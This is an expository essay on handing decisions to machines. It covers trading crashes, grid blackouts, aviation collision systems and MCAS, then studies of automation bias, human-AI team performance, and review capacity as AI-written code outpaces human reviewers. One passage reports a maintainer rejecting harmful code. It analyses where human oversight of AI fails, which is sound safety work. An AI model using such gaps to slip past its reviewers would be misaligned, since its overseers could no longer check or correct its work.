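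The Polish economist Oskar Lange was more optimistic, claiming in an essay published in 1967 that a computer could solve in less than a second the equations that markets solve slowly by trial and error. Hayek's argument suggests that getting the numbers to put into the equations is harder than solving them. A shopkeeper, for example, may notice that customers are losing interest in a product before any sales record shows it. Bar-Yam similarly argues that calculating how to allocate a country's oil would be very difficult for a computer, and that collecting the data and sending out instructions would often be impossible anyway.

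Computers have far more data and processing power now than when Bar-Yam was writing in 2002. The limit in his argument depends on the capacity of whoever is in control, so a central machine may well be able to coordinate more than any committee. Part of that advantage could disappear if rival companies and governments also use machines, because each machine would then have to respond to their more complex behaviour. If a person still has to understand and approve every major decision, that person's capacity again becomes the limit.

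Putting a single machine in charge of everything would also create a risk. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam note that mistakes made at the top of a hierarchy affect more of the system and are harder to reverse. If 100 towns write their own rules for managing floods, a mistake in one town's rules may damage only that town. If they all follow one computer's instructions, a mistake could flood every town before anyone notices it.

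## Loops already left to machines: markets, power grids and aircraft

Stock exchanges, power grids and airliners rely on machines for some decisions that people would make too late. Official investigators have reconstructed several serious failures in these fields second by second, so we can see how long people had to respond, what they did, and which mistakes they had made long before.

### The Flash Crash

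On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the start to the E-mini. This is a futures contract on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators at length and analyses every account that traded the E-mini that day.

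At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, with traders already nervous, a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts early on, then resold contracts, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program's target would be 900. If traders exchanged those same contracts twice in that minute, the target would be 1,800, even though no new buyers had arrived.

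The E-mini fell 3% between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., according to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, a timeline by SIFMA, a financial industry association. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported that high-speed firms traded 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds just before the exchange's safeguard stopped trading, while the price fell a further 1.7%. Orders to buy had shrunk from about $6 billion that morning to $58 million.

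At 2:45:28, the safeguard halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It was meant to stop a chain of automatic sell orders from pushing the price more than six index points at once. During the halt, traders could still place, change or withdraw orders, but the exchange completed no trades. It then set a new price by auction, as it does at the start of each day. Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise, although the fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

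Nobody can work out in five seconds why a market is falling, so the halt probably helped by giving buy orders time to collect. It came in time because nobody had to decide to use it. Prices might have rebounded anyway, though, and we can't tell from a single case.

The halt covered only the E-mini. In the market for individual shares, many firms' systems paused automatically to give staff time to assess the situation. The pauses protected each firm, but together they removed so many buyers that some sell orders could be matched only with placeholder bids as low as one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The main indices closed about 3% down, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

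People still disagree about the cause. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, replied that the fund's sale was legitimate and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. But volume is a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. Kirilenko and colleagues found that all the intermediary firms, fast and slow, never held more than 6,000 contracts together, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. They also found that the high-speed firms traded in the same pattern as on the three previous days, so a sudden change in their behaviour does not explain the crash. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the market by placing large orders that he planned to cancel (Encyclopedia.pub lists 22 criminal counts). He later pleaded guilty to two of them, but how much he contributed to the crash remains disputed.

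### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large American broker, had no automatic stop of this kind when its software failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, customers' orders set off an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later change to the code had left this function unable to detect when it had filled an order, so it kept trading.

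Knight's system made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake. It lost more than $460 million.

From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff noticed large positions building up. Their monitoring screen gave no alarm, did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers fail in the same way. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect.

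The account in which the unwanted trades collected had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to any control that could stop orders. If the positions grew steadily, they passed $2 million in about a second. A machine could easily have enforced that limit, which would have prevented nearly all of the loss. The SEC concluded that a simple check by a second technician could have caught the missing code before the market opened.

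### Do trading pauses calm a market?

After the Flash Crash, American exchanges introduced price bands for individual shares. For most large companies, nobody can trade more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, the share can trade only between $95 and $105, which rules out sales at a cent. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

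Circuit breakers stop the whole market. Under current American rules, trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless it is late in the day. At 20%, the market closes until the next day. Fifteen minutes is long enough for people to read the news, check their positions and raise money to buy.

The American circuit breakers halted the market four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded the next year that the halts had calmed trading. But its members had helped design the rules, and nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without halts. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath found more mixed effects in *How effective are trading pauses?* (2019), a study of pauses in individual shares on Nasdaq. The pauses helped traders find a new price, but afterwards prices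 moved more and trading cost more than they would have without the pauses.

A circuit breaker can also speed up the fall it is meant to stop. Investors who expect a halt may sell at once because they fear being unable to sell later, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. In 1994, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam used a theoretical model to show how it could arise. In 2003, David Cho and colleagues tested for it on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where a share could not move more than 7% in a day. They found that prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower one.

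In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, shares fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within about two minutes, which closed the market. The authorities suspended the system that evening, after four days of use. Investors had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency, but the two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who waited risked being unable to sell. The American thresholds are six or seven points apart, so investors have less reason to rush after the first halt.

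The evidence that price bands prevent absurd trades is therefore much stronger than the evidence that halts calm frightened investors. A band needs only a recent price to work, whereas a halt's power to calm investors depends on what they expect to happen when it ends.

### How a power grid protects itself

Power stations must supply as much electricity as people use at every moment. If a large station fails in Europe, the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 50 cycles per second. When it falls to about 49, automatic load shedding disconnects some customers, and more if the frequency keeps falling. One town may lose power for an hour to prevent a day-long blackout across the whole country. Engineers and regulators choose the thresholds and the order of disconnection in advance, because an operator would take too long to choose between towns.

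Other automatic devices disconnect a generator, transformer or line when its voltage or current becomes unsafe. This keeps expensive equipment from burning out, but the rest of the grid then has to run without it.

On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power, some for as long as 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its findings appear in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives a fuller account of them. Together they provide this timeline:

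| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 megawatts (MW) of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects across several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
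| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

The cause was high voltage. Power plants help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. When a plant disconnected to protect itself from high voltage, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected.

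The loss of step with Europe came 22 seconds after the first large disconnection and three seconds after the second. Shunt reactors, which are large coils that also absorb reactive power, could have helped, but only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to decide to connect the rest and then switch it in by hand, and there was no time to do so.

Some of those reactors were off because operators had switched them off in the previous half hour, when power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid and the swings pulled the voltage down. Operators stopped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but both steps raised the voltage.

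EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage on the morning of the incident. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 shunt reactors and reconnected five lines. Software that warns operators of new dangers typically runs only every five to fifteen minutes, so several quick changes can leave them relying on an outdated analysis. EPRI, a research institute, wrote the review for Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with an interest in who is blamed, but the list of actions comes from an earlier ENTSO-E report.

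During the Iberian blackout, automatic load shedding started as designed but did not help, because engineers had built it for a shortage of generation and low frequency. EPRI notes that disconnecting customers can even make high voltage worse, since lightly loaded lines tend to run at a higher voltage. The Iberian grid also separated automatically from its neighbours, quickly and safely, so the rest of Europe kept its power, as heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* points out.

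### What people had failed to plan

Most of the failures that ENTSO-E identified were months or years old. Spanish rules required solar and wind plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so the plants did not respond when the voltage changed. Several large conventional plants often absorbed less than they should have and faced no penalty. Spain also allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, although the usual European limit is 420 and some plants could disconnect at 435. Other plants had set their protection to disconnect them even sooner.

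One decision came the night before, when a power station that could control voltage became unavailable and nobody replaced it. That left fewer such units scheduled than on any other day in 2025, according to EPRI.

The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), rejected the blame, arguing that its reactors worked correctly but could not replace the continuous voltage control that generators were obliged to provide. After the final report, it insisted that it "did not fail" (Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026)). But pv magazine reported that operators had no live display of the gap between the reactive power they needed and what generators supplied.

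Even the official definition of a voltage incident was based on slower events. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces a passage explaining that Spain's voltage was more than 10% too high for 16 seconds, but that this did not count as a violation because the rules require more than 30 seconds. The panel recommended that grid operators switch reactors automatically and update their defence plans to handle fast changes in voltage.

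### Collision commands and the Überlingen accident

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates when they will be closest. If two aircraft are on course to pass too close, each crew first hears a warning. Between about 15 and 35 seconds before the closest point, the two systems coordinate opposite commands, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The system selects the manoeuvre, though in most aircraft a pilot still moves the controls.

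On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system commanded a climb, while the Boeing's commanded a descent. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction, and the Boeing's crew followed their system. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the systems' commands, killing all 71 people on board.

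The controller did not know about the machines' commands. He was alone, watching two screens while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled his main telephone line and part of his radar system's collision warning. German investigators found that the rules for pilots were incomplete and partly contradictory about whether to obey the controller or the machine. The year before, two Japanese airliners had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of the machine's.

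In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, made clear that pilots must follow a collision-avoidance system's command even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports the command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the danger has passed. In those seconds the system's commands are more useful than a controller's judgement, because the controller sees older positions and cannot coordinate both crews as quickly. The rule also removes the delay of choosing between two instructions.

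### When the machine was wrong

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, had a new automatic function called MCAS that pushed the nose down if the wing met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and the one it used that day was wrong by about 21 degrees.

The captain used a switch on his control column more than 20 times to bring the nose back up. Each time, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later. Meanwhile, false readings and alarms from the same sensor kept the crew busy. Soon after the captain handed control to the first officer, the aircraft dived, about 11 minutes after take-off.

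The crew of Flight 610 could have used two cockpit switches to cut power to the motor that moved the tail. A different crew had done this on the same aircraft the day before, with help from an off-duty pilot, and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and assumed any crew would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Flight 610's crew did not work out what was wrong in time.

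After a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, regulators grounded the model. Boeing's revised MCAS compares readings from two sensors, does nothing if they disagree, and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep. Pilots can overpower it by pulling on the control column.

### Where taking people out has worked

Leaving decisions to machines has worked best when the machine has a narrow goal. A collision-avoidance system has to keep two aircraft apart for less than a minute, and engineers can check afterwards whether it did. An unnecessary command usually takes an aircraft a few hundred feet off its altitude. But a narrow goal is not enough, since MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX flight-control software that contributed to two fatal crashes, had one too.

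Quick feedback lets a machine correct itself. A load-shedding system disconnects customers one group at a time, measures the grid's frequency after each group, and stops once the frequency has recovered. Knight's system produced feedback within seconds, but that feedback was not connected to the software that placed the orders.

Designers learn where a machine goes wrong from many trials. Engineers have tested collision-avoidance rules on very large numbers of simulated encounters, and commands in real flights are common enough to learn from too. They revised the rules for reversing a command partly because of the Überlingen collision. Grid engineers had long experience of falling frequency, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the Iberian collapse as the first of its kind.

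A machine also needs a safe state to fall back to. An exchange can stop trading, and most investors will be no worse off for waiting five minutes. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback is a crew who can fly without the automation. This works only if the crew understand what to switch off. The fallback must also be safe for the whole system. The Spanish power plants and the American trading firms each withdrew to protect themselves, which made things worse for everyone else.

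These conditions come from a handful of cases, mostly failures, so they are a reasonable guide but not a tested theory. Political decisions usually lack all four. Ministers who considered a lockdown in 2020 had conflicting goals, slow feedback and few earlier pandemics to learn from, and waiting was not a safe fallback because cases kept doubling.

Some military tasks are closer to these loops. A warship's automatic gun has to hit an incoming missile, its sensors show within seconds whether it has, and the crew can test it repeatedly against targets. Deciding whether to start or widen a war is much more like the minister's problem, except that the enemy also adapts. Investors who knew China's threshold sold before the market reached it. An enemy who knew the threshold for an automatic counterattack could stay just below it, or trigger the counterattack on purpose and blame the other side.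 There may be no safe fallback, because holding fire can lose a ship and opening fire can start a war. Responding to a warning of nuclear attack is the extreme case, since a launch cannot be undone and nobody can practise on real attacks.

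## How well people supervise machines

When people hand a task to a machine, they usually keep someone to watch it and take over if it fails. A pilot monitors the autopilot, for example, and a doctor checks the diagnosis that a program suggests. This arrangement depends on the supervisor noticing a failure and knowing what to do about it. Psychologists have tested both abilities for decades and found that supervisors often fail at both.

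### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained many of the difficulties of supervising machines in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but designers make mistakes too, and operators have to cope with them. Operators also keep the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. Inner Airmanship (2018), an aviation website, quotes Bainbridge's warning that these can be "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and that designers may have given little thought to helping operators do them.

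Operators also lose skills they don't use. An experienced plant operator can change a setting in a few actions, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. A novice overcorrects, so the output swings above and below the target. Someone who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may have become a novice again. Yet people usually take over because something has gone wrong, when the plant needs unusual actions that demand more skill than normal. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that switching from monitoring to controlling takes time, which delays decisions just when speed matters most.

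Bainbridge cited experiments in which even motivated people could watch effectively for rare events for only about half an hour. She also pointed out that if a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operators are poorly placed to judge whether those decisions are right.

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied how supervisors lose situation awareness, the understanding of what is happening, what it implies and what is likely to come next. Participants in their experiment worked on a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. When the program failed, people with low awareness took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris thought people lost awareness mainly because they had stopped working things out for themselves and were passively following the program.

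One remedy is to automate only part of a task so that the operator stays involved. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber tested several ways of dividing the work between person and machine. People performed better in normal conditions when the machine carried out the actions, but they recovered less well when it failed. A company that judges automation by its results in normal conditions will therefore miss this weaker recovery.

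### Accepting wrong advice and missing silent failures

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or its silence, over other available evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a nurse might give the wrong dose because a computer recommended it. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine did not prompt them. For example, a nurse might ignore a patient's blue lips because no alarm has sounded.

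In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how well people catch an automatic aid's mistakes in a simulated flying task. Participants who had only ordinary instruments responded to about 97% of the events that needed action. Participants who had the same instruments plus the aid responded to only about 59% of the events it did not flag. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it. The participants were students, not trained pilots.

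Professionals make the same errors. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists were shown suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
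|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The figures do not predict error rates in real clinics, because the AI was simulated and a hospital would probably not keep a product that was wrong so often.

People can also trust a machine too little. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severe narrowing of the aortic valve. Working alone, they misdiagnosed about a fifth of the severe cases. The AI gave every severe case a high probability, yet their misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly with its help. A general warning to be more sceptical would have made their diagnoses worse, so a supervisor has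 to know when to trust a machine.

### Does a person improve on the machine?

The main benchmark is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combines 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measures differences in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' g). A value of 0.5 means that one group's average was half a standard deviation better than the other's.

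People working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23), so on average, using only the better one would have been more accurate.

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |
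| People better than AI when alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than people when alone | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the last two rows. People scored 81% at recognising birds in photographs, AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. If so, human checking becomes less useful as AI improves, unless the checkers improve too.

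These experiments ended in June 2023 and mostly involved older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

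Combinations of people and AI did better in the newer experiments when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that asking a person to check a finished decision may be a poor use of their skills.

A more hopeful explanation is that most experiments gave people no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. Only ten included conditions where participants were told the correct answers as they went along. When participants received these answers and explanations of the AI's advice, humans and AI together tended to outperform either alone (g = 0.30, though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48). When participants received explanations but no answers, the human–AI combination did worse (g = −0.31). An explanation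 can make bad advice more persuasive, and people who never learn the outcome cannot find out which explanations to distrust.

None of these experiments randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between them may explain the result. Many real supervisors also cannot get good feedback. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because software rates him as dangerous, nobody learns what he would have done if released.

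Average accuracy is also an incomplete measure of what a supervisor contributes, because in critical decisions it matters more whether people catch rare, serious failures. Suppose a bank employee wrongly blocks ten £1,000 transfers that the software had correctly approved, but stops a fraudulent £10 million transfer that it had missed. The employee has made the decisions less accurate overall but saved the bank £10 million.

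### A diagnostic system that gets worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice such a failure. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. They call the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. They told all the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

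In fact, the researchers had chosen the advice themselves. It was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed a picture of a different recording from the one playing, as a further clue that the system had broken down.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They were more accurate than the AI in every block except the first, when the AI was right 90% of the time, so they caught some of its errors. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

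Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, and could then revise it. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and many recommend it as a way to reduce automation bias. It did not help here. In the last block, this group scored 52%, while the group that saw the advice first scored 65%. Guessing would have given 50%, because half of the recordings were normal.

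The group's initial answers did not get significantly worse during the experiment, so participants could still tell many of the sounds apart. They lost accuracy by changing their answers to match the AI's advice. That advice was always wrong in the last block, so anyone who switched to agree with it gave up a correct answer. Schlicker and colleagues found that participants' self-confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and suggest that the advertised 96% made them doubt their own judgement.

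This was a small laboratory study of one skill. The AI also got worse much faster than most real systems would, which should have made the problem easier to notice. But doctors in a clinic can examine the patient and often learn later whether a diagnosis was right, while the published procedure includes no step where participants saw the correct answers. The result is good evidence that an independent first opinion is not a sufficient safeguard, but weak evidence that it generally makes things worse.

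### How many cases people can review

Even an excellent supervisor needs enough time for each case. Suppose λ cases arrive per hour, and each of c reviewers can complete μ reviews per hour. They keep up only if

λ < cμ

If 100 cases arrive per hour and each takes two minutes to review, a company needs at least four reviewers. Each reviewer can complete 30 cases an hour, so three can handle only 90, and the backlog would grow by ten cases an hour to reach 80 by the end of an eight-hour day.

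Four may still be too few if delay is dangerous, because cases arrive unevenly. The table gives the average wait before a review starts, calculated with a standard queueing model in which cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time.

| Cases per hour | Reviewers | Share of capacity in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 67% | 24 seconds |
| 100 | 4 | 83% | 2 minutes |
| 115 | 4 | 96% | 11 minutes |
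| 120 or more | 4 | 100% | Grows without limit |

With four reviewers, a 15% increase in cases makes the wait more than five times as long. If the number of cases doubles every four months, 800 will arrive per hour after a year. The company will then need 27 reviewers. If it still has four, they will have 18 seconds for each case.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company that faced this problem. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

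| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Based on these figures, the number of changes with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, slightly more than the number of reviewers, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Each reviewer therefore did about as many careful reviews as before, and most of the extra changes got either an approval without comment or no human review.

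By the available measures, quality did not suffer. The company accepted a similar share of changes (91% before and 85% after), and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Perhaps many of the human reviews were never necessary. But developers reverse a change only once somebody notices a fault, and a security hole can stay hidden for years. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that slower damage is possible. The company had new software and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may find the shift harder.

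Projects that publish their code show a similar tendency. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. For contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Other AI-written changes also got less review, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for differences between contributors. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that developers closed most joint human-AI changes without an explicit review.

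AI-written code may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code. He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but the time from the first human review to acceptance was about 20% longer.

When AI reviews code, somebody still has to supervise it. An AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code if the two were trained on similar data. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who used AI for reviews still reported difficulty with the volume of work. This does not show that the tools fail, because overloaded teams may be the most likely to adopt them.

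### When the law requires a supervisor

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it, for instance with a stop button. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When a system identifies someone from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

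These duties demand more than a rule that somebody must sign each decision. But awareness of automation bias may not help much. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that the bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The requirement for two reviewers also protects less if both see the same confident recommendation first.

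In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies from around the world and argued that people usually cannot do what the policies expect of them. Worse, the policies can make officials more willing to use a faulty algorithm, because they assume someone will catch its mistakes. A city might refuse to let unreliable software cut off people's benefits automatically, yet accept the same software if a clerk approves each case. If the clerk almost always agrees with the software, people will still lose benefits because of its mistakes.

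Before a government agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan. This is a good rule for software that will make thousands of similar decisions, because the agency can test the software beforehand. The rule is harder to apply in an emergency, when there may be no time for a trial and the old way of deciding may also be dangerous.

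A nominal supervisor can also end up taking the blame for an accident, even if they had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the machine and the company behind it.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 partly fits this description. An Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but American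 accident investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter the inattention that supervising automation produces.

### What effective oversight needs

Supervisors need information, time, competence and authority. In the heart-sound experiment, participants lacked information about whether the AI was still reliable. The software company's reviewers lacked the time to comment on most changes. People lose competence when they only watch, as Bainbridge warned. A supervisor without authority may see a problem but be unable to stop the machine, or may hesitate because the company punishes people who stop it without good reason.

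Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed a similar list in 2024. They wrote that an overseer must have an understanding of the situation, the power to affect it, self-control, and suitable intentions. A tired or bored supervisor may lack self-control, and one whose bonus depends on approving cases quickly may have the wrong intentions.

Oversight sometimes works. In an incident the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, a human maintainer rejected harmful code. But one success cannot show how often reviewers miss such code, so an organisation that wants to know would have to measure it.

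Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, suggests that companies plant known errors in the work and count how many reviewers catch. Airports already do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. If screeners miss too many, managers can retrain them or give them more time. The method also gives reviewers the feedback that most experiments leave out, and the planted errors make real ones seem less rare. It works best for frequent decisions with clear right answers. For a decision that someone may face once in a career, an organisation has to rely on exercises, and people may behave differently when they know nothing is at stake.

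## False alarms and the human decision to launch nuclear weapons

No leader has ever had to decide whether to answer a real nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, so the evidence about this decision comes from war plans, exercises and false alarms. Long-range missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and they cannot be recalled. Detecting an attack, deciding how to respond and carrying out that decision must all happen within that half hour, and the worst possible error would start a nuclear war that nobody intended.

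### From detection to launch

The United States keeps the option of launch under attack, which Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* describes as firing American land-based missiles after Russia has launched an attack but before its warheads land. These missiles stand in fixed silos, so they are easy targets. According to War on the Rocks, the United States adopted this posture in 1979 out of concern that it could not retaliate after losing them.

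Bruce Blair, a nuclear analyst and former missile launch officer, estimated how long each step would take. The table is based on his *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

| Minutes after Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rockets |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are |
| 4 to 9 | Officers alert the president and call advisers |
| 9 to 10 | A commander briefs the president on the options |
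| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 20 | The president gives the order and the Pentagon transmits it |
| 20 to 27 | Crews verify the order and fire the land-based missiles |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

This gives the president about seven minutes to think. Lewis estimates "at best 2-3 minutes", while The Japan Times (2017) reported an earlier estimate by Blair of at most ten. The radars that check the satellites' report cannot detect the missiles until 10 to 15 minutes after launch. By Blair's figures, a president who waits for the radar data has two to seven minutes left.

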